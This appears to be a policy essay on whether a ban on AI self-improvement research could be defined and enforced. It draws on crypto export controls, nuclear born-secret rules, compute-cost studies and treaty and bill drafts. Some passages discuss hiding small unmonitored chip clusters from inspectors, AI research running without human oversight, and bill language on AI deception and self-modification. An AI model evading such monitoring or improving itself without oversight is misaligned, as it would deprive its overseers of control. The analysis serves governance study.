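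Licensing had more effect on companies. Software firms could fairly easily get approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape therefore sold a 128-bit browser in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from the export version in eight days by trying keys on spare computers. A 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as much work to find the same way.

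Volunteers were harder to control. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Printed books were exempt from the export rules, so supporters published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program legally. The State Department had already allowed exports of a cryptography textbook while refusing to allow exports of a disk containing the textbook's code.

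Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing system was unconstitutional, because it let officials block publication without clear standards or prompt court review. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left room to regulate what code does when a computer runs it.

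President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls in late 1996, but strong products still generally needed a licence. The government lifted most of the remaining restrictions in January 2000. The lawsuits added pressure, as did American companies that were losing sales. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

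The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, where the seller was a large American company with a lot to lose. They did little to stop people who were willing to look for it. They also left a security problem. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some modern browsers and websites to use the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s.

### Information that is "born secret"

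In 1939 a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research so that Germany could not use it, an appeal that Time's *Doomsday* compares with the 1974 pause. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. American journals began withholding papers the following year, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that his foreign colleagues had stopped publishing on the subject. He took this as a sign of a secret weapons project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

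After the war, the United States replaced voluntary silence with law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their explosive material is "born secret", as lawyers call it, meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists unless the government releases it. Most other official secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The rule covers even ideas that private citizens work out from public sources. Disclosing born-secret information with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help another country can bring ten years in prison, and the government can ask a court to block publication.

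In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren blocked *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had written it using public literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Warren accepted that the article was no do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly restricting the press.

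The injunction lasted about six months. The lawsuit prompted other people to look for the same information. An investigator for the magazine's side found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had released it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur historian of nuclear weapons, that contained much of what Morland had written. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed the article in its November issue. The born-secret rule is still law, and no higher court decided whether it was constitutional.

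The rule has lasted partly because the government rarely has to test it. Most people who know the details of weapon design work for the government or its contractors, and they sign secrecy agreements, which courts enforce more readily than the rule. In 2001 the Energy Department did classify a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed privately, but the company wanted American partners and licences, so it had good reason to cooperate.

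The difficulty of getting fissile material has probably limited the spread of nuclear weapons more than secrecy has. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to classified information to design a fission bomb. They produced a credible design from public sources, but would have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build it. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs before Morland's article appeared.

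### Physical acts and information

When a clinic illegally transfers an edited embryo, the ban still restrains everyone else, because the next violator needs another clinic and another patient. But a single disclosure of a secret can end the restriction for everybody. If 1,000 people know a secret and each has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Over five years it falls below 1 percent.

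Enforcing a ban on publication can make matters worse, because officials who sue to suppress an article signal to readers that it is probably accurate. Closing a laboratory does not teach anyone to repeat its experiments. American courts are also much more suspicious of bans on publication than of limits on dangerous laboratory work.

A leaked secret does less damage if people still need something scarce to use it. A bomb design is of little use without the right uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone with a personal computer could run PGP. Regulators in biology have mostly restricted the physical step rather than the information. China and Japan punish the transfer of an edited embryo, although anyone can read how CRISPR works. The 2026 American policy on dangerous pathogens generally permits research done only on a computer but applies when scientists propose to make the organism.

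AI research involves both information and physical resources. A new training method is information that others can copy, as they copied PGP. Testing the method takes chips and electricity, so a limit on experiments would be more like the biological cases. But the main penalty in those cases was the loss of federal grants, which would matter little to the private companies that lead AI development.

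| Restriction | Cost of the work | Physical traces | Commercial demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing | Low for a fertility clinic | Embryos, patients and children | Small, but start-ups have appeared since 2025 | One known violator; bans remain |
| Recombinant DNA | Low for a biology laboratory | Altered bacteria and laboratory supplies | Small in 1974, large by 1978 | Pause held for seven months; looser rules followed |
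| Gain-of-function research | Moderate; higher for the most dangerous microbes | Virus samples and secure laboratories | Small | Much federally funded work paused; little is known about the rest |
| Cryptography exports | A personal computer | Almost none | Very large | Strong encryption spread abroad; most controls ended in 2000 |
| Nuclear weapons information | Low to write down, very high to use | None for a document, large for a bomb programme | Almost none | Magazine published; the law remains |

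## How cheap and dispersed is AI self-improvement research?

The fewer chips it takes to test a new training method, the less a ban could rely on controlling chips. Regulators could restrict the research by controlling data centres if useful tests always took thousands of chips, but if a handful is enough, they have to watch the researchers as well.

### What 36 inventions cost to develop

The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) by Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and later helped write its draft treaty. The paper catalogues 36 inventions used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, or in their predecessors. All 36 concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

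For each invention, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. One of the 36 inventions is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100 at half its peak 16-bit speed could repeat all those experiments in less than a day.

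Nine of the inventions took a negligible number of operations to develop. Several of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so engineers can check them without training a whole model, though the tests may still require many chips. For example, ZeRO, which spreads the data needed for training across many chips, required hardware about 50 times as fast as an H100.

Barnett then asked which inventions researchers could have developed under a compute cap. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap of roughly 10²¹ total operations, the level OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in about a day and a half using fast 8-bit arithmetic, so a cap on chips is much looser than a cap on operations unless it also limits running time. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic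 progress dramatically. He thought the same of American export controls on chips, because rival states probably already had enough hardware for this research.

Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed ones and the early trials that led up to the published work. He also left out most of the later tests of whether an invention still helps in a large model. His totals therefore understate the compute researchers used. They may still exceed what researchers needed, since people with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. Companies such as OpenAI and Google also keep many of their methods secret, and those may have taken more compute to find.

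Published inventions are also using more compute. Among those that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continued to 2028, the median invention would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. A cap below that level might slow progress noticeably, but the trend comes from years when leading laboratories had plenty of chips, so it doesn't show how much they could have done with fewer.

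Barnett also excluded post-training, in which developers teach a model to reason, write code and follow instructions. This omission has become more important. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that when pretraining gets no better, open models' scores on a broad index of capabilities still rise 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Barnett thought post-training research probably needed less compute than pretraining research, but that this could change as companies spent more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

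### Inventions that work best at scale

A method that is cheap to find may still be expensive to benefit from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small Transformer, usually one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for methods they could not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

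The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the size of training runs in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage for an early Transformer.

The other large gain came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, advised developers to increase model size faster than data. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. Kaplan's team had misjudged the balance partly because its test models were small. By 2023, correcting the mistake had improved training efficiency by a factor of about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, this correction and the switch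 to Transformers made up 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a group with few chips would gain less from new methods than a large company, and it might not recognize the best ones. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress itself, which makes them more optimistic about compute caps than Barnett.

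The 352-fold figure depends on extending a trend far beyond the experiments, so a small error in the trend's slope would change the figure a great deal. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap with Transformers.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer gained the most from scale, yet its inventors needed just eight chips. Only a very strict limit on small experiments would have prevented its discovery, but a limit on large training runs would have removed most of its value.

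A more recent example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. A run takes minutes and costs a few dollars in chip rental. In 2024 contestants introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The Chinese company Moonshot later used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, but its engineers first had to fix problems that appeared only at larger scale. AI agents now contribute to the contest, and METR reports in its *Notes* that it has studied which advances came from agents and which from people.

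### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would hold back a project with plenty of labour. The question is becoming urgent because AI could soon supply nearly unlimited research labour while chips stay scarce.

Economists describe such a case with a production function. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the amount of compute for experiments, both set to 1 today. If the two matter equally, the speed of research is

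S = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is −1, replacement is hard, and even infinite labour would only double the speed of research while compute stayed the same. If ρ is −0.2, the limit is 32 times. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no limit. Small differences in ρ therefore lead to very different forecasts.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that labour could easily replace compute, but another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that both had to grow together. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

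Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, argued the same year that compute would probably not be a severe bottleneck early on, because abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones sooner. Barnett expects some of the same adjustments under a cap. The objection is that some effects do not appear in small models at all, as Kaplan's team found with data and model size.

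Evidence from 2026 has not resolved this. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) combined published training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, which one H100 can perform in a few hours. At that scale, newer text collections reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer model designs and training methods 3.7-fold. Much of the gain from data came from better filtering of web pages. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could look for such improvements by trial and error, so this result favours Davidson's side.

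But Patel and Han warn that the gains may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity and does best with carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. They also think many new designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a small test cannot measure.

The best evidence is probably inside the companies. Tenobrus, who works at METR, wrote in November that gains in compute efficiency appeared to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). That suggests that better methods matter a great deal, but it does not show that a small group could have found them, because the companies that did had huge clusters. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in October, Anthropic described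 its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that knowledge alone would help its rivals, though most of them also have many chips. Scher concludes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

Whether labour can replace compute affects which part of a ban matters most. If compute is a tight bottleneck, controls on chips would also hold back secret research, however many automated researchers a group could run. If labour can replace compute, a group with a small cluster and a good model might make real progress, and the ban would have to restrict the research itself.

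### What sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. They chose this limit partly because smaller clusters are harder to find and partly because few individuals own that many chips. Their draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² operations and forbids most runs above 10²⁴.

An H100 can perform at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a fast 8-bit format. Sixteen of them working at half that speed perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ a second. An unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore reach 10²² operations, the level at which a run needs approval, in 7.3 days, but would take two years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, which would take the same cluster about six years.

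Better methods shorten these times. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After four years at that rate, a task that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 81 times fewer, or about 1.2 × 10²². The same sixteen chips could then finish it in nine days, and the cluster would be no easier to find.

Newer estimates are lower. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023, where the earlier study had found 2.8. Patel and Han measured gains that multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. After four years of gains at 2.1 times a year, the sixteen chips would take 38 days to do the same task, and at 1.9 they would take 56. These slower rates would delay the nine-day result by two or three years.

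Progress under a ban might be slower still. Much of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from using the Transformer in ever larger training runs, and that part would stop growing if training runs stopped getting larger. But their figures leave out recent advances in post-training, and Scher and colleagues worry that one invention could bring several years of progress at once, with little warning.

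Some data from 2026 suggest that progress in pretraining has sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text before any post-training, measured by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the results for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On average, the probability that models gave the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year at the earlier rate and about 17 percent a year at the later one.

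Algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times as fast, because a company can also reduce the loss by using more compute or data, and OpenAI's figures do not separate these causes. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used compute it already had. The figures fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure, although the later model was far more capable.

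The measurements may also be less reliable than they look. Mowshowitz notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces during the period, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and stressed that the measure does not reflect reinforcement learning.

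Threefold a year therefore remains a reasonable historical figure to plan with, but the true rate could be higher or lower. If methods were improving tenfold a year, which nobody has shown, the sixteen chips would reach the nine-day result in less than two years.

### How many people could do the research

The number of possible violators depends on how much skill the work takes. Scher and colleagues give several counts:

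| Group | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | A head of research at Amazon said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Six model reports name 2,708 contributors; other companies publish no full lists |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
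| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions | Includes 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |

Scher thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. An authority could plausibly keep in touch with that many, and they are less dispersed than a group that size might be. Three of the six model reports came from American companies and three from Chinese ones, so two governments have power over most of the largest employers.

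The smaller counts suit a ban that aims to stop the next frontier model. They are less useful for a ban on finding new methods, because outsiders sometimes find them. Eight people wrote the Transformer paper, and Muon came from a public contest. Scher expects that if academics and others with few resources make any progress, it will be slow or come through an entirely new approach to AI. That seems right for any one of them, but a treaty would have to work against all of them for decades.

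AI systems that do research would change the number of researchers because people can copy them. Training a skilled human researcher takes years, and each one can work on only one project at a time. Training an AI model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but anybody who has the file can start another copy in minutes. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that each eight-chip server in its large cluster produced about 14,800 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at a little over 20 per second for each user, which is about 700 conversations at once. Two servers on their own would be less efficient but could still run hundreds of copies.

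Those copies would be less useful than hundreds of good researchers, because at present they need people to choose problems and correct mistakes, and they tend to make the same errors. They would also use chips that the group needs for experiments, so their benefit depends on how scarce compute is. But once a model can do the work without much help, the number of possible researchers would depend on who had the model and enough chips to run it, and counting skilled people would no longer give a useful limit.

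Scher thinks copies of an AI system that does research would be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if small models that run on home computers became good enough to do the work. But he also sees an advantage for inspectors, since constant surveillance of a scientist raises serious legal and moral objections and monitoring an AI system raises fewer.

### The missing clinic

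He Jiankui could edit embryos in his own laboratory, but to make a child he needed the cooperation of hospitals and couples, any of whom could have refused or reported him. A pregnancy also takes about nine months and ends with a child whose DNA doctors can test.

An AI researcher with sixteen chips needs no patient or licensed institution. The equipment draws about 20 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of even half that size. The result may be a code file that the researcher can keep private. Turning the discovery into a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, and that training run is the nearest equivalent to the fertility clinic in germline editing. But better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, while cheaper gene editing still requires a pregnancy.

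## Can AI self-improvement research be defined in law?

Laws against gene-edited babies depend on one physical act, the transfer of an edited embryo into a uterus. A court can decide whether that act happened without asking what the scientist hoped to learn.

The closest equivalent in AI is a large training run. It has a location, a start date and an electricity bill, and developers need one to make a new frontier model from scratch. But researchers also train models to test ideas, and these experiments differ from frontier training runs mainly in size, so lawmakers would have to choose the size at which the law applies. Another possible equivalent is the point at which a company starts using a newly trained model to help develop its successor. This is closer to what people fear about self-improvement, but it may only mean that engineers open a different program on the same computers.

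Existing proposals draw the line in five main ways: by the purpose or effect of the research, the capability of the resulting system, the compute used, who does the work, or a measured score. Six ordinary activities help to show how much each would cover:

- A faster attention algorithm. Attention is the step in which a Transformer compares pieces of text with one another. FlashAttention, published in 2022, gives the same result as the standard method but moves less data in and out of a chip's main memory.
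- Interpretability work, which examines what happens inside a trained model, often to make AI safer.
- A coding assistant that engineers use at an AI company.
- Automated tuning, in which software tries many training settings and keeps the best.
- A medical model, such as one that reads scans or helps to find drugs.
- A new design for an AI chip that does more calculations per watt.

### The purpose or effect of the research

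Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading the treaty's compute limits
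- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a Research Controls division would sort this research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. Nobody could do prohibited research, and governments could not support it by funding, teaching or publishing it. The proposal does not specify which activities belong in which class, and Scher's later paper on verification also leaves open what to prohibit.

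The chip design is the easiest of the six cases, because Article VIII restricts it by name. The medical model is exempt as long as the research behind it does not advance general abilities. That condition matters because many medical models start as general-purpose ones, and a better way to teach a general model to read medical records may also work for teaching it law or programming.

FlashAttention is harder to classify. The paper reports that the method trained GPT-2 three times as fast as a common implementation, but trained BERT only 15 percent faster than the record-holding one. A lawyer could call the gain dramatic or modest, depending on the comparison. Interpretability work is legal unless it leads to better training, and researchers may not know whether it will until they have finished. Automated tuning may be routine engineering in one project and a new training method in another.

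The draft's commentary is broader than its text. In it, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would have to cover all research that "might make AIs more efficient to train" or more capable. Many machine learning papers describe something that might do either. A scientist who had read only the article could think a small improvement was legal, but would probably not risk it after reading the commentary.

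Scher and colleagues write so broadly because, if a treaty banned only today's methods, researchers could work on a different kind of AI that the wording missed. They admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. They also accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here. A vague rule may also deter law-abiding researchers more than a precise one would, but some of them would then give up safety research that the treaty's supporters want.

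### The capability of the result

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September 2026, defined the banned systems by what they can do. It included any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also included AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part would have banned human-level systems, which most people would not call superintelligent.

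The bill they introduced on 23 September appears to be narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it bans systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, Associated Press, 2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". A system that only equalled people would therefore fall outside this part of the permanent ban.

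That difference matters for self-improvement because an AI that was only as good as a skilled AI researcher could still speed up research enormously, since a company could run thousands of copies. The September summary would have covered such a system if it also matched people at a broad range of other tasks. The later wording might not cover it until it had helped to build a better system.

Both versions need a standard of human performance. The summary does not specify whether a system has to match an average adult or the best expert in each field. By late 2026, AI models were far better than most people at mathematics and programming, so whether companies were already breaking the law could depend on which standard applied.

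All six activities would be legal as research under this definition. A medical model could outperform every radiologist at reading scans and remain legal, because that is only one domain. The coding assistant is the most likely to become illegal, because the models that write code for AI companies are general-purpose and also answer questions about law and medicine.

AI self-improvement might become illegal sooner for another reason. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as only a warning sign. If the bill does ban self-modification, it could cover existing tools. Claude, for example, writes most of Anthropic's code, presumably including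 some of the software that runs Claude.

A limit on capability targets the danger directly, and Scher and colleagues would have preferred one. They rejected it because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" what an AI will be able to do before training. A company could therefore create a banned system by accident and find out only when it tested the system. Sanders and Casar's bill deals with this partly by requiring companies to submit plans before they develop advanced AI, and partly through its temporary pause. The bill's sponsors used compute to define which systems count as advanced.

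### The compute used

Stan reports that the bill's pause applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. It would require approval for training above 10²² operations and ban training above 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train either model again, even though both fall below the American bill's threshold.

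The treaty sets a lower cap, 10²³ operations, on further training of models that existed before it took effect. Many of those models are free to download, so governments could not stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications.

Engineers can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, and inspectors can check that number without judging anybody's motives. Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, since a number leaves less to argue about than a description. Under their draft, officials would also assume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence, so a government would not have to prove intent.

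But a limit on operations does not cover much of the research. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 1/250 of the operations at which the treaty would require approval. FlashAttention saves time even though it performs slightly more operations, because it recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them. An unmonitored cluster using it could get further in a week while the official count stayed the same.

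A better chip has a similar effect. The treaty measures unmonitored clusters by their computing capacity, so fewer chips would fit within the allowance if they were faster. A chip that was no faster but used less electricity would count the same as an existing one, but it would be easier to hide. This is one reason Scher and colleagues restrict chip design separately.

When tuning is automated, it is unclear what counts as one run. The draft includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches" (trying many combinations of training settings). If a company trains 200 small models with 10²⁰ operations each, the search totals 2 × 10²² operations and needs approval, although each model uses only a hundredth of the limit. Scher and colleagues do not define "large-scale", and a company could describe the same work as several unrelated experiments.

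A compute limit can also cover too much. ESM3, a protein model that biologists can use in drug research, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2024, slightly more than the treaty would allow. The head of the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, but the United States and China could each veto any exception.

The coding assistant is an example of a larger gap: the treaty counts operations that change a model's parameters, but not those used to run a finished model. A company could use millions of copies of an existing model to look for better training methods without adding to the count, although the search might break Article VIII. Scher and colleagues recognized that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at such work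 for this gap to matter. That assumption is much weaker now that the Anthropic agents have outdone two human researchers, as they did in 2026.

The draft also contains a list of approved techniques, which may be its most useful legal device. Developers could use only listed techniques in runs above 10²² operations. Inspectors would only have to check whether a new algorithm was on the list, not predict whether it advanced AI toward superintelligence. If somebody invented FlashAttention after the treaty took effect, developers could not use it in a large run until the technical body approved it. The same rule would apply to a new training method that made models more honest, so slow approval could hold back safety work too.

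### Who does the work

Kaplan and others at Anthropic worry more about AI research without people in charge than about AI research in general. Kaplan wrote in December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A law could ban AI research by AI systems without restricting human researchers.

Taken literally, that would outlaw old and harmless practices. Developers used software to tune training settings long before language models could write programs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats self-improvement as a spectrum and calls for speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. At the mundane end of the spectrum, Anthropic has for years used AI models to speed up the calculations on its chips and to write code that filters data.

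FlashAttention is a faster calculation of that kind. Under a ban based on who does the work, it would be legal if a person wrote it and illegal if an AI did. If an engineer asked an assistant for five ideas, rejected four and improved the fifth, it would be hard to say who had done the work. The chip design raises the same problem, and legislators would also have to decide whether work on hardware counts as AI research. A literal ban would also hinder interpretability research, because it would stop AI systems from helping people understand other AI systems.

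A weaker rule would require human involvement. Anthropic's June essay, as Nolan summarized it, was about AI that builds its successors "without humans driving each step". But a company could involve a person in every step while giving them little control, for example by having agents run 500 experiments overnight and a researcher approve them all in the morning.

Legislators could instead limit the share of research that AI does, but they would need a way to measure it. The figures companies have published on AI's part in their work all measure different things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. Outside checks are still difficult. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's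 research, it found that much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, would temporarily keep new models out of AI research. Older models could continue doing that research, and the rule would not require measuring shares.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, during which it will not apply a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This wording again makes the restriction depend on purpose. An engineer could use the new model to repair the billing system but not the training code. Interpretability research would be allowed if it aimed at safety, even though the results might later improve training.

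Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls waiting periods promising. His group's model suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a wait of 14 days by about two weeks, though both estimates are very uncertain. He prefers a cap on the compute companies use for AI research, but that also requires a definition of AI research. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, so the waits would total 84 days.

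Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggests barring only the company with the top-ranked model from using that model for frontier research. He argues that the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it is, but this holds only until a rival uses the best model to build a better one. The rule would also need an official ranking, and the leading company would have an incentive to rank second.

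### A measured score

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart their systems become and require safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The suggested measure was perplexity, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier. He argued that developers could use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

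To calculate perplexity, a tester gives a model a text and records the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. For N pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the log-perplexity, or loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that predicted every piece with certainty would have a loss of zero.

On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece a typical probability (geometric mean) of 37 percent, and the mathematical model gave it 47 percent. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to about 50 percent. Small differences therefore matter a great deal, and at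 the rate METR calculated for 2026, a measurement error of 0.01 in loss would equal about three weeks of progress.

Perplexity avoids some problems of the capability definition because it is a single number and nobody has to decide what human performance means. Developers can also measure it before they teach a model to carry out tasks. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

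He nevertheless sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes. Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the figure by how they set up training or format the test. A limit on loss would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan supports the first point with scores on a broad index of capabilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a worse loss of about 0.902 but scored 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

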